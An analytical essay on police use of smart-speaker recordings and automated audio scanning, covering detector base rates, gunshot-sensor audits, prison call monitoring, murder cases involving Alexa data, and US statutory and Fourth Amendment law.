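In the large scan, only about one hit in 1,100 is real. The detector works as well as it did in the small search, but there are now a million innocent clips for every relevant one, rather than 49. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Because of it, a judge can learn almost nothing from a figure such as "90% accurate" without the false-alarm rate and an estimate of how rare the crime is in the recordings.

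For half of the hits to be real, the detector could flag only 90 innocent clips out of 100 million, or roughly one in 1.1 million. That false-alarm rate is about a thousand times lower than the 0.1% in the example, and even 0.1% may be optimistic. The speech detector that Borodin and colleagues tested still let invented words through on 1.3% of clips without speech, and detecting speech ought to be easier than detecting a crime. A 1.3% false-alarm rate would produce 1.3 million false hits.

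A second detector could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 81 true hits and about 100 false ones would remain. But two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes, and both would probably flag a convincing murder on television.

People could also check the hits. At 8 seconds each, 100,000 clips last about 222 hours, which one person could hear in under six weeks of full-time work. That is feasible in a serious case. But a stranger would listen to about 100,000 recordings that had nothing to do with a crime, many of them from inside people's homes, to find 90 that did. Checking the hits also wouldn't reveal the 10 crimes that the detector missed.

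The small search works because police already know that there was a shooting, and roughly where and when. Its result depends on one of the 50 clips containing the shooting, which is far from certain given how little most smart speakers record. If there is a one-in-ten chance that such a clip exists, the share of hits that are true falls from about 95% to about 64%. A single hit would still give a detective a lead worth checking, whether or not it could justify an arrest.

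### What the computing would cost

A hundred million 8-second clips add up to about 222,000 hours of audio. One of the faster systems that Srivastav and colleagues tested transcribes 3,390 hours of audio per hour on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, so it could transcribe all the clips in about 66 hours. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, that would cost about $130. The most accurate system on the leaderboard in March 2026 would take about 420 hours and cost roughly $850.

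A commercial transcription service would charge more, about $67,000 for the clips at an illustrative price of 30 cents per hour of audio. None of these figures includes finding and copying the recordings, running a language model over the transcripts, or paying people to check the results. Still, a large company could easily afford the transcription, and a police department might consider even the commercial price reasonable in a murder investigation.

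Recording ten million homes all day would produce 240 million hours of audio daily. The fast system would need about 71,000 chip-hours to transcribe one day's audio, or nearly 3,000 chips running around the clock. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $142,000 a day, or some $52 million a year. The commercial service, at 30 cents per hour of audio, would cost $72 million a day.

Those speeds come from tests on short and mostly clear recordings. Software that transcribes dinner-party conversation more accurately may be far slower. One system submitted to the distant-microphone contests was designed to be efficient, though not optimised for speed, and it took 2.46 hours to process each hour of audio. At that rate, keeping up with 10 million homes would take about 25 million machines. Cheap transcription of everything said in a country's homes is therefore possible today only with a great many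 errors. That may change, since both speed and accuracy are improving.

### Gunshot sensors in New York and Chicago

Gunshot sensors show how a detector for a rare sound performs outside the laboratory. New York has more than 2,000 outdoor sensors from ShotSpotter, a system owned by SoundThinking. When they pick up a possible shot, software classifies the sound and a SoundThinking employee reviews it, ideally in under a minute. Most sounds are dismissed. If the reviewer thinks a sound was gunfire, the company alerts the police, who send officers to the scene.

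The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, published in June 2024, covers eight months of alerts from 2022 and 2023. Police confirmed shootings after between 8% and 20% of these alerts. Of the 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, dismissed 47 as something else, such as firecrackers, and found no evidence either way for the other 771. The auditors estimated that officers had spent about 427 hours on the alerts they did not confirm.

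Someone can fire a gun and leave no evidence for police to find, so an unconfirmed alert may still be correct. The share of false alerts that June could have been anywhere from 5% to 87%. The police department argued that later investigation might confirm more shootings, but it did not track whether that happened.

It also argued that the sensors bring officers to the scene faster. The auditors found that officers arrived an average of 1 minute and 38 seconds sooner than they did after emergency calls about shots outdoors. The department replied that the real difference was larger because people hesitate before calling. Nobody had called about 33 of the 122 confirmed shootings, so without the sensors police might not have known to go. This is probably the best evidence in the audit for keeping the sensors.

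The contract instead set a target of 90% for a score that divides the number of alerts by the number of alerts plus missed shootings, so false alerts improve the score. In February 2022 the company sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, which gave it a score of 78%. Another 165 alerts, all of them false, would have raised the score to 90%. Contracts for audio searches should avoid measures that improve with false alerts.

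SoundThinking disputed the audit, saying the auditors were focusing on the wrong metrics, according to Smart Cities Dive. *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter* (Bratton, Morial and Clark, 2024), published on the company's website, points to a recent rise in shootings and urges officials to use every tool they have. The comptroller, Brad Lander, later declined to register the contract renewal. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* cites breaches of the city's procurement rules and criticizes the lack of a penalty for false alerts.

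Chicago's figures are similar. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *CPD’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, which is 9.1% of all the alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. SoundThinking replies in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that the inspector general examined how police used the system, not how well it detected gunfire, and had to work with incomplete data. Both points are fair, and the missing data could have made the figure too high or too low.

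A scan of home recordings would have several disadvantages compared with ShotSpotter, which detects one very loud type of sound, uses several sensors to locate it, and has a person review it before anyone calls the police. New York also placed its sensors mainly in areas with many shootings, which raises the share of alerts likely to be real. A program searching millions of homes for any sign of violence would have a vaguer target, far more innocent noise to sort through, and usually only one device recording each sound.

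### Microphones that listen for screams

Gunshot sensors such as ShotSpotter's can also pick up voices. In 2019 the Policing Project at New York University found that ShotSpotter posed "relatively limited privacy risks", but saw a small chance that someone could use it for deliberate voice surveillance. ShotSpotter says it has adopted the project's recommendations, which included storing less audio on the sensors and refusing requests and subpoenas for that audio.

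Flock Safety went further with its "distress detection" feature. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, warned about the feature in October 2025, and Flock later changed "screaming" to "distress" in its advertisement. Flock dropped the feature in July 2026, saying it had decided to do so "after careful consideration and community consultation".

In an article that Techdirt republished, Matthew Guariglia of the EFF argues that the feature could have sent armed police to any loud encounter in the street and would have broken eavesdropping laws in several states. He also sees it as a warning that police and companies will find new uses for microphones once they are installed. Flock responded to complaints about accuracy by saying, "No acoustic system is perfect, and we don't claim otherwise."

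Guariglia gives no figures for how often the feature was wrong, but the base-rate problem would affect it considerably. People scream at football matches, on fairground rides and when a friend jumps out at them. Even a detector that recognised every scream perfectly would send police to many people who were in no danger.

### Monitoring prison phone calls

The closest existing system to a language model that searches conversations for crimes is probably in American prisons. Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to prisons and jails, began building AI tools from its large store of recorded calls in 2023, according to Business of Tech (2025). Futurism reports that Securus trained one model on seven years of calls by prisoners in Texas. By December 2025 the company had been testing the technology for about a year. Scripps News quotes its president, Kevin Elder, as saying that the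 technology can detect in real time "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated".

Securus says that the system has helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity. Critics object mainly to how the company got its data. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* points out that prisoners know their calls are recorded but probably don't know that the recordings could train an AI model. They often have no other way to talk to their families. Bianca Tylek, who runs the prison rights group Worth Rises, complains that Securus does not pay prisoners for this data and is "actually charging them while collecting their data".

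Prison calls should be easier to search than home recordings. The speaker is holding a phone, there is usually no television crime drama in the background, and the prison already knows who placed the call. Crimes may also come up more often in these calls than in ordinary requests to a voice assistant, so a larger share of the hits would be real. A system that worked well on prison calls could still fail badly on home recordings.

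Successful cases alone cannot show how well the technology works, even in prison. For that, Securus would need to publish how many calls the system flagged, how many of those were innocent, and how many crimes it missed. Some of this would be hard to count, because if staff step in early, it may be impossible to tell afterwards whether a caller had a serious plan or was only boasting.

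## Demanding one household's recordings

Police who want recordings from a single home hardly need software to search them. If the people there speak to the assistant six times a day, two days would produce about 12 recordings. If each lasts 8 seconds, a detective could listen to them all in under two minutes. The harder questions are what legal authority the police need and how likely the recordings are to help.

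### Deaths near a smart speaker

In November 2015, James Bates called 911 from his home in Bentonville, Arkansas, and said he had found his friend Victor Collins dead in the hot tub. Police searched the house the next month and found an Echo in the kitchen. They served Amazon with a warrant for audio, transcripts and other text records from a 48-hour period, according to EFF. Amazon handed over Bates's subscriber information and purchase history but refused to produce recordings or transcripts. In February 2017, after the state said it would enforce the warrant, Amazon asked the court to quash it.

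The court never ruled on that motion, because Bates agreed to release the recordings. Amazon handed over what it had from 21 and 22 November 2015, according to Police Magazine's *Amazon Hands Over Echo Data in AR Murder Case*. A judge dismissed the charges in November 2017 at the request of the prosecutor, Nathan Smith. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Charges dropped in hot tub death* reports that Smith had obtained nothing incriminating from the Echo and thought the evidence as a whole supported more than one reasonable explanation. The Echo was in the kitchen and the hot tub was outdoors, so the device was unlikely to have recorded the death.

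In January 2017, someone stabbed Christine Sullivan and Jenna Pellegrini to death in a house in Farmington, New Hampshire. Security cameras had filmed Timothy Verrill with the two women and later filmed him leaving alone. Police seized an Amazon Echo, but the company would not release the device's data without a court order. According to Lexipol's *Alexa, Don’t Witness These Murders!* (2019), the judge found probable cause to believe that the device could have captured the murders or the removal of the bodies. His order, which ABC13 quotes, required Amazon to send recordings from 27 to 29 January to the court.

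A year later, according to 6abc, it was still unclear whether the speaker had held any evidence. Verrill's first trial ended in a mistrial in 2019 for other reasons. State police had failed to pass on interviews, phone data and other material, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Brief for the State of New Hampshire* (2022). A second jury convicted Verrill in April 2024, and he received consecutive sentences of 45 years to life for the two murders, according to the department's *Timothy Verrill Sentenced for Second-Degree Murders of Christine Sullivan and Jenna Pellegrini*.

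In the Florida spear case, Silvia Galva died in July 2019 after a fight with her boyfriend, Adam Crespo, who told police it was an accident. Police sought audio of the attack and of "any events that preceded or succeeded" it, according to the warrant quoted in Fox Business' *Police seek clues from Amazon's Alexa in killing of woman*. Amazon turned over several recordings. Crespo's lawyer welcomed this and said he believed they would reveal the truth, according to ABC News' *Audio from Amazon Echo Dot could sway investigation into woman killed* (2019).

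A jury convicted Crespo of second-degree murder in August 2025. A judge sentenced him to life in prison that October, as Law&Crime's *Man who killed his girlfriend with a spear* (2025) reports. Budimlich's *Adam Crespo* cites a *South Florida Sun Sentinel* report that none of the recordings was useful to the prosecution. Crespo's lawyer would presumably have relied on them if they had supported his client's account.

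Recordings proved more useful in two European cases. In Regensburg, Germany, a court sentenced a man to ten years for the manslaughter of his former girlfriend in December 2019. According to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog, a speaker in her bedroom recorded him giving a command shortly before midnight and another at 3 a.m., by which time she was probably dead. It recorded nothing in between, but the commands showed that he had been in her flat. Amazon's European office agreed to provide the data a month after prosecutors asked for it. German law excludes some recordings of people's private lives from evidence, but the court admitted these because the crime was so serious.

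In October 2022, Daniel White murdered his wife, Angie, at their home in Swansea, Wales. *Man jailed for wife's murder with help of Alexa recordings* (Quann, 2023) reports that detectives found the couple's voice commands in Alexa's cloud storage. The prosecutor used them to build a timeline, set out in the BBC's *Daniel White strangled and slit wife's throat in their home* (2023). Angie White asked Alexa for "volume three" at 3.03 a.m. Her husband told it to stop at 3.16, then gave a command downstairs while out of breath. The prosecution said this was when he fetched the knife. He asked for a light at 3.18 and for the television to be turned off at 3.19.

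Neighbours heard banging and screaming, but the timeline came from five ordinary voice commands. White had confessed by phone and pleaded guilty, so no jury had to assess the recordings and the court used them in sentencing. He received life with a minimum of 20 years and 10 months.

The useful recordings in Germany and Wales came mostly from killers deliberately talking to the device. A timestamped transcript would have preserved much of their value, though it would not have captured White's breathing or shown whose voice it was. These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often recordings help investigators, because newspapers cover unusual murders and may never hear about cases where police obtained only routine requests, such as for the weather.

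A magistrate should probably ask what police expect the recordings to show. With ordinary use, a speaker has only about a 2% chance of recording any of a five-minute attack, which is well short of a fair probability that it recorded the killing. But over two days it will almost certainly have recorded something, and the times and voices may show who was home. Police can more easily justify a warrant to find that out, provided that who was home is in dispute.

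### Amazon's First Amendment argument

In the Bates case, Amazon argued that an ordinary warrant was not enough. It said the First Amendment protects people's freedom to seek the books, podcasts and information they ask Alexa for. It argued that Alexa's answers are also protected, both because they contain material the user requested and because they are Amazon's own speech, much like a search engine's results. *Alexa*, a post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, adds that Amazon also worried people would stop using their devices freely if the government could easily obtain what they said.

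Amazon therefore wanted the state to prove a compelling interest in the recordings and a sufficient connection between them and the crime. EFF agreed that the Bentonville police had proved neither.

Amazon's position had support in *Amazon v. Lay* (2010), in which a federal judge in Washington state held that the First Amendment barred North Carolina's tax agency from demanding records linking customers' names to the books and films they had bought. But the Supreme Court had rejected a similar argument in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), after police searched a student newspaper for photographs of a violent demonstration. The Court held that a warrant was enough even for material the First Amendment protects, although judges must apply the warrant rules with "scrupulous exactitude".

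Solving a murder is a compelling interest, so under Amazon's test most cases would depend on the recordings' connection to the crime. That would help stop police from collecting a household's recordings merely because there was a smart speaker in the room. The free-speech argument is much weaker for ambient audio, such as shouting in the background, because no one is asking Alexa for something like a book and Alexa is not responding. For those recordings, the Fourth Amendment gives a household better protection.

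### What a subpoena, a court order and a warrant can obtain

The Stored Communications Act, the US federal statute of 1986 on access to data that communications providers store, distinguishes content from account records. Content is the substance of a communication, such as what someone said or wrote. Account records include the customer's name and when they used the service. The government needs stronger grounds to obtain more revealing data:

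| Demand | What the government must show | What it can obtain under the Act's text |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually just relevance to an investigation, with no judge's approval in advance | Name, address, payment details, length of service, session times and internet addresses; some stored content if it notifies the customer |
| Court order under section 2703(d) | "Specific and articulable facts" showing that the data is relevant and material | The same basic details and other account records; some stored content if it notifies the customer |
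| Warrant | Probable cause | Account records and all stored content, with no duty to notify the customer |

Recordings and transcripts are content. Amazon made the same distinction in its first response in the Bates case, releasing account details and purchase records but withholding the recordings and transcripts.

Some records are harder to classify. A log entry showing that an assistant switched on the bedroom light at 3.18 looks like a record of device use, but it also reveals what someone asked for. A company lawyer would be wise to demand a warrant for any log detailed enough to reconstruct the request.

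The police can also ask a company, without a judge's approval, to preserve data while they seek legal authority to obtain it. Under the Act, the company must then keep what it has for 90 days, and the police can renew the request once. Preservation could matter a great deal for a household that uses Google's assistant with history turned off, since Google would otherwise delete the transcripts within a day.

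### Whether the Act covers a request to an assistant

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act in 1986 with email and rented computing in mind. The Act covers electronic communication services, which let users send or receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. If someone uses Alexa to call their sister, Amazon easily fits the first category because it is carrying a communication between two people.

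A request for the weather is different because Amazon is the recipient. The request itself probably counts as an electronic communication, since the Act's definition is broad enough to include sounds sent over a network. But a company does not become a communication service just by receiving messages. In *Crowley v. CyberSource* (2001), a federal court in California held that Amazon's online shop was not a communication service, even though customers sent it information.

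Amazon fits the second category better, because it processes the sound and stores a history that the customer can review. But the Act's rules for these services apply to content that the provider holds solely to store or process it for the customer, and Amazon also uses Alexa recordings to improve its software. In 2024, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they could use customers' content for their own business purposes. Amazon could face the same argument, though the state's supreme court later took up the case.

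If the Act did not apply, the government would not have to follow its steps, and companies would not be bound by its limits on what they may hand over voluntarily. The Fourth Amendment would still restrict what the government could demand. Courts have had little occasion to decide whether the Act applies, because companies and police have generally treated these recordings as content that requires a warrant.

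### Why a subpoena is not enough for recordings

According to some guides, police can obtain smart-speaker recordings with a subpoena, and the text of the Stored Communications Act partly supports this. The Act requires a warrant for messages that a communication service has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for content held by a remote computing service, the government may instead use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order if it notifies the customer, though it can delay that notice.

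*United States v. Warshak* (2010) makes it very risky for the police to rely on that text. Federal investigators had obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails from his internet provider with a subpoena and then a court order, but without a warrant. The federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit compared email to letters and phone calls, and held that customers reasonably expect their emails to stay private even though the provider could open them. The government therefore needed a warrant, and the Act was unconstitutional where it allowed investigators to obtain emails without one.

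The agents had relied on the Act in good faith, so the court still admitted the emails. An agent who used a subpoena to get voice recordings today would struggle to claim the same good faith, because the problem is now known.

*Warshak* binds federal courts in only four states, and it concerned email. The judges also left open whether a provider could defeat the expectation of privacy by telling customers that it would audit, inspect and monitor their messages. Amazon tells customers that its staff review some Alexa recordings, and a prosecutor might cite this, but reviewing a tiny sample to correct mistakes is quite different from monitoring an account. *Chatrie* also weakens the argument that no warrant is needed, because it narrowed the third-party doctrine.

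In practice, the companies' own policies usually decide the matter. Amazon tells law enforcement that it does not produce content in response to a subpoena, and Apple and Google also require a warrant for content. After the Florida killing, Jonathan Mayer, a Princeton professor and former technologist at the Federal Communications Commission, likewise said police can get the recordings with a search warrant, according to Sophos. A subpoena can reveal whose account it is, but anyone who receives one demanding the recordings themselves has good grounds to refuse.

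The New Hampshire judge granted a "motion to search in lieu of a search warrant" after finding probable cause, which shows that a document's title is a poor guide to the legal standard applied. A court order based only on relevance would be a much weaker ground for taking the same recordings.

### Secret demands and published counts

A household may not learn that police have its recordings. When the government has a warrant, the Act does not require it to tell the customer. Amazon says it normally notifies customers before disclosing content, but a judge can forbid this with a nondisclosure order. The judge must have reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, prompt a suspect to flee, lead to evidence being destroyed or witnesses being intimidated, or otherwise seriously harm the investigation. The Act sets no maximum length for these orders.

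A suspect who could use a phone to delete an Alexa history is an obvious reason for secrecy. That reason is weaker once the company has preserved a copy, and weaker still after an arrest, when the judge could let the secrecy order expire.

Companies' transparency reports reveal little about government demands for voice-assistant data. Lexipol reported in January 2019 that Amazon was receiving fewer than 500 search warrants a year and complying fully with fewer than half. That count covered all kinds of stored data, so nobody could tell how many warrants concerned Alexa. A count of warrants also doesn't show how many people they exposed, since one warrant may seek two days of recordings and another several years.

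The compliance figure is also easy to misread because it does not show why a company complied only in part. Amazon's first response in the Bates case, which contained account details but no recordings, would presumably not have counted as full compliance. But a company can also fall short of full compliance because it has already deleted some of the data.

### Taking the speaker or the phone

Police can also seize the device itself and search it. The Fourth Amendment applies to that search, but the Stored Communications Act does not, because it governs demands to providers. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that officers generally need a warrant to search a phone even after lawfully arresting its owner.

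The Arkansas police tried this while Amazon was resisting them. They obtained a second warrant for the Echo and Bates's two phones, and extracted data from the Echo and one phone, but could not get into the other phone because it was encrypted. The Echo probably held little recorded speech, because Amazon keeps the recordings on its servers. It may still hold settings or identifiers that help police work out which account's recordings to request from Amazon.

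A phone with the Alexa app is more promising, since it may contain recordings or transcripts. But the app can also fetch the account's history from Amazon's servers, so an officer who opens it while the phone is online may search far more than the phone holds. A warrant for the phone does not clearly allow that, so police who want the online history should request it explicitly and specify the dates. A defence lawyer should check whether the phone was offline during the search.

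The New Hampshire order, as quoted by ABC13, described the speaker by its FCC ID, which every unit of the same model shares. A serial number or the name on the account would identify one household's device more precisely.

### Guests and children

A demand for one account can produce recordings of several people. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so a defendant generally cannot have evidence excluded on the grounds that police violated someone else's privacy. Verrill faced this obstacle because the Echo was not his, whereas Bates was both the defendant and the account holder.

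A guest's position ought to depend partly on how the device came to record them. If their conversation set off a friend's speaker by accident, it is harder to say that they voluntarily gave their words to Amazon than if they had asked it for a song. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota v. Olson* (1990) that an overnight guest can expect privacy in the host's home. A lawyer could argue that this should cover a recording made there, but a court might well disagree because the recording is on a company's server under the host's name.

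Wiretapping law offers a second argument. Fradella, Grispos and Joun explain in *Your robotic vacuum is a witness* that laws against secretly recording people extend to devices in the home, but that courts can still admit the recordings as evidence. Federal law bars illegally intercepted conversations from court, but an interception is illegal only if it was intentional, which is difficult to show for a false activation. The surviving claims in *Garner*, by people who lived with devices they had not registered, may help establish when a company is responsible for such recordings.

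Children are even less able to protect themselves. A four-year-old can talk to Alexa without understanding that a company keeps the recordings, and the account usually belongs to a parent. The Stored Communications Act has no separate rule for children's speech. If a parent is the suspect, police may obtain the child's recordings along with everything else. If a parent agrees to release them, as Bates did with his own, the child may have no say.

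A judge can reduce this exposure when issuing the warrant. The judge could limit the order to the relevant hours and have the company send the recordings to the court first, as the New Hampshire judge did. The court could then remove a visitor's phone call or a child's bedtime conversation before any detective heard it. Reviewing 12 short recordings this way would take a few minutes.

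## Deciding whether a scan of stored audio is a search

Companies already insist on a warrant for one household's recordings, so courts have rarely had to decide whether the Constitution requires one. That question would matter if police wanted to scan everybody's recordings. If such a scan is not a "search", police face only the limits that Congress and the companies impose, however many homes it covers.

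A court would have to decide whether people keep a constitutional interest in audio they let a company store. It would also have to decide whose audio the police have searched, since software processes everyone's recordings but people listen only to the ones it flags.

The request "find every recording with a scream" is a useful test of the competing answers. Suppose a company holds ten clips from each of 10 million households, and one clip in 2,000 contains a real scream, usually from a child, a film or someone who was startled. A detector that catches 90% of the screams and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other clips would return about 45,000 screams and 100,000 mistakes. The program would have processed recordings from every household, and if each hit came from a different household, people would listen to recordings from about 1.5% of them.

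### Bank records, dialled numbers and phone masts

The government's argument that it needs no warrant starts with two Supreme Court decisions. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips. He had voluntarily given the information to the bank, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and he took the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same reasoning to the numbers a man had dialled from his home telephone. Someone who asks Alexa for the weather also voluntarily gives information to a company, so the recording has no protection if those decisions are read literally.

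But neither case concerned what people said. The telephone company carried Smith's voice as well as the numbers he dialled, but police recorded only the numbers, and *Katz* still protected the conversations.

The Court first refused to extend the third-party doctrine to a new kind of digital record in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police investigating a string of robberies had obtained, without a warrant, records of the phone masts that Timothy Carpenter's phone connected to. The Court held that getting seven days of these records was a search. They revealed far more than a list of dialled numbers, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Carpenter had also not "shared" the records in the normal sense, since his phone produced them automatically and people can hardly live without one. The Court left open whether police could get records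 covering a shorter period without a warrant.

Hundreds of courts have since applied *Carpenter* to other technologies. *Brief of Amici Curiae Law & Technology and Fourth Amendment Scholars* (Butler, Iorio and colleagues, 2026) identifies three factors that have mattered most in those rulings: how revealing the data is, how much of it the government searched, and whether the person disclosed it voluntarily. The answer is clear when all three point the same way, but smart-speaker audio is a mixed case. It can be extremely revealing, but a typical household produces less than a minute of it a day, and how voluntarily people disclose it is debatable.

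### The reasoning in *Chatrie*

*Chatrie* made the amount of data much less important in deciding whether a search occurred. After a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia, police used a geofence warrant to get location records from Google, including two hours of Okello Chatrie's. The government argued that this was not a search, but on 29 June 2026 six Supreme Court justices held that it was. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five of them, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by different reasoning.

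Kagan first compared Google's Location History records with the phone-mast records in *Carpenter*. Location History could place a phone within about 20 metres and estimate which floor of a building it was on. The phone-mast records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth of a square mile to four square miles. They logged his location about 101 times a day, while Google commonly logged a phone's location about 720 times a day. Police could also use Google's records to see who had been at any place, such as a crime scene, a protest march or a private home.

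Her next point, probably the most important one for audio, is that hardly anyone knows phone-mast records exist, but people used Location History as a journal, to remember a restaurant or see how far they had walked. The Supreme Court majority compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars. People may keep all of these on Google's servers and still reasonably regard them as their own and expect the government not to look at them.

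The government replied that two hours of location data reveals very little. Kagan disagreed, because two hours is long enough for a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a criminal defence lawyer. More fundamentally, a search does not have to uncover much. An officer who opens someone's front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house. Police could also pick the two most useful hours from a record of nearly everywhere Chatrie's phone had been, which Kagan thought helped the government and did little to limit its power. A time limit would also have been easy to get around. If police could take six hours of data without a warrant, they might take the morning and then come back for the afternoon.

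The remaining issue was the third-party doctrine. The government stressed that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on, as only about a third of Google's account holders had. Kagan answered that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on, including when they set up Google Assistant, and often warned them that their devices would not work correctly without it. Google's prompt did not explain how often it would record their location or that the government might get the records.

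She also thought the government misunderstood how people use phones. Sending an email or saving a photograph online also means choosing to use a particular service and leaving private material with a company. If that choice were enough to forfeit Fourth Amendment protection, little would remain protected. The Supreme Court therefore held that people do not give up their privacy merely by doing "the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

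### From a phone's location to a voice in the kitchen

Much of this applies even more strongly to a smart speaker. A recording captures what someone said, whereas Location History shows only where a phone was. It also usually comes from inside a home, where the Court has been strictest. Kagan relied on *United States v. Karo* (1984), which held that police conducted a search when they used a radio beeper to learn whether an object was inside a house. The government conceded to the Supreme Court that tracking someone into a home for two hours would "probably" be a search. A clip from a kitchen can reveal who is there and what they are arguing about. Since seeing only a rug inside a home is enough to make a search, it should not matter that the clip lasts only eight seconds.

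The comparison with email also helps. Alexa customers can replay and delete their recordings, much as people could look through their Location History. Few probably use their old requests as a journal, though, and many did not know that the company had kept them. A prosecutor could argue that a forgotten archive is more like *Carpenter*'s phone-mast records, but that would not help much because the Court protected those too.

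The analogy is weaker for smart speakers because Kagan's reasoning depends heavily on the fact that more than nine in ten Americans own a smartphone and carry it almost everywhere. Nobody needs a smart speaker, so a household that sets one up has arguably made a real choice. But the majority also rejected measuring how many people use a service before deciding whether that service has Fourth Amendment protection. The same assistant often runs on both devices, and it would be strange to protect a request made through a phone but not the same request made through a speaker.

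A more serious difference is that the user is speaking to the company itself. Google delivers an email to someone else, but Amazon's own software receives and answers a request to Alexa. The Court has long held that people take the risk that whoever they talk to will repeat what they say. In *Hoffa v. United States* (1966), it found no Fourth Amendment violation when a government informer reported what the union leader Jimmy Hoffa had said in front of him. Amazon also uses the recordings for its own purposes.

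This argument has some force for a deliberate request, but *Chatrie* makes it hard to win. The Supreme Court found that users had not truly shared their Location History with Google, even though Google used it to improve its own products. Asking a machine to set a timer is also rather different from confiding in an associate. Butler and colleagues similarly argue that letting a company process data automatically is not consent to a police search.

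The case for protection is easier to make for recordings from false activations, because the people speaking did not choose to send Amazon anything. The government could argue that the buyer knew the device made mistakes, since Amazon has told customers so, but that argument would not work against a guest or a child. Ambient audio therefore has the strongest claim to protection, and a scream would usually be ambient audio.

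In *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, Kerr (2026), a Stanford law professor who supported the government, offered the Court a different test, based on whether the user controls the stored material the way a renter controls the contents of a storage locker. By that test, people keep their rights in emails and in files they save online. Kerr doubted that Location History qualified, because users could delete entries but could not decide what Google put there or edit it.

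An Alexa customer has the same limited control. But the customer supplies the words, as the writer of an email does, while Google generated the location records. The locker test could support either result for deliberate requests. It fits false activations badly because nobody chose to store those recordings, although it would be perverse to give people less protection for recordings they never meant to make.

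Kerr also argued that *Carpenter* applies only when technology greatly increases the government's power, and that Location History had not done so. The brief quotes Richard Salgado, who used to run Google's law-enforcement work, as saying that geofence warrants were not "much more than investigative lottery tickets". A scan of smart-speaker audio might also rarely produce evidence, since an ordinary speaker is unlikely to have recorded the crime. The majority mentioned the uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work but gave it no weight in deciding whether a search had occurred.

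A court that follows *Chatrie* should therefore find that a household keeps a protected interest in its recordings. The government would have its best chance of arguing otherwise when the recording is of a deliberate request to a stand-alone speaker, because the user chose both the device and to talk to it.

### Gorsuch's property route and the dissents

Gorsuch would stop asking what privacy people can reasonably expect and rely on the words of the Fourth Amendment, which protects "papers" and "effects". He concluded that Location History was one of Chatrie's effects, meaning his personal property. Google's terms called it the user's information, Chatrie could edit, export or delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorised access. Several states also treat computer data as property. Chatrie still owned the data even though Google could use it for some purposes, just as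 a driver who gives the car keys to a valet still owns the car.

An Alexa customer could make much the same argument about recordings they can replay and delete. The argument would be harder to make about the transcripts that Apple stores under changing random identifiers, because no customer can point to a particular transcript as theirs. Guests would also struggle to make it, since they could hardly claim to own a recording in a friend's account.

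Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, thought that *Miller* settled the case. Chatrie had let Google use his location for its own business, including advertising, and so took the risk that Google would disclose it. Alito also stressed that the data covered only two hours around a visit to a public place, and that phones work well without Location History. He complained that the Supreme Court majority had given no way to tell which company records now need a warrant, and asked about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments, a list that could easily include voice requests. He thought the third-party doctrine still covers such records, but expected the majority's reasoning to extend to them eventually.

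In a part of the dissent that no other justice joined, Alito argued that police had received a spreadsheet of facts about where Chatrie had been, which Google produced from his files, rather than the files themselves, and that people do not own facts about themselves. On that view, a company could tell police that a smart speaker at a certain address had recorded a scream at 11.42 p.m., as long as it did not hand over the recording. This is hard to reconcile with *Karo*, where the beeper also gave police a bare fact about the inside of a house.

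Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's discussion of the third-party doctrine but wrote separately to say that she did not dispute *Carpenter*. She objected that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements. A scream in a bedroom is not a public movement, and if a false activation recorded it, nobody disclosed it voluntarily, so a case about ambient audio might well attract more than six votes. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of Alito's dissent arguing that the Court should not have decided the question in this case.

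### Drug dogs and contraband

Even if households keep an interest in their recordings, the government could argue that a program which reports only screams does not invade that interest. The best support for this argument comes from cases about drug dogs.

In *United States v. Place* (1983), agents had a trained dog sniff a traveller's luggage. The Supreme Court said this was not a search, because the bag stayed shut and the agents could learn only whether it contained illegal drugs. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), an agent tested white powder that courier staff had found in a damaged parcel. The test could show only whether the powder was cocaine. The Court held that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine, and that a negative result would reveal "nothing of special interest". In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the Court applied the same rule when police walked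 a dog around a car during a traffic stop.

The dog-sniff cases depend on the test revealing nothing except contraband. Screaming is legal, so if police learn that someone screamed in a particular house at midnight, they have usually learned something private and lawful, perhaps that a child has nightmares or that a woman is in labour. These cases therefore cannot excuse listening to the hits. They could help the government only with the households that produced none, which are like the suitcases that a dog sniffs and ignores.

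The theory also requires the dog to be accurate. Justice David Souter, dissenting in *Caballes*, called the infallible dog "a creature of legal fiction" and cited tests in which dogs gave false alerts between 12.5% and 60% of the time. When a dog is wrong, police open an innocent person's bag. In the scream example, about 69% of the hits are mistakes, so most of the clips that people hear would not contain what police asked for.

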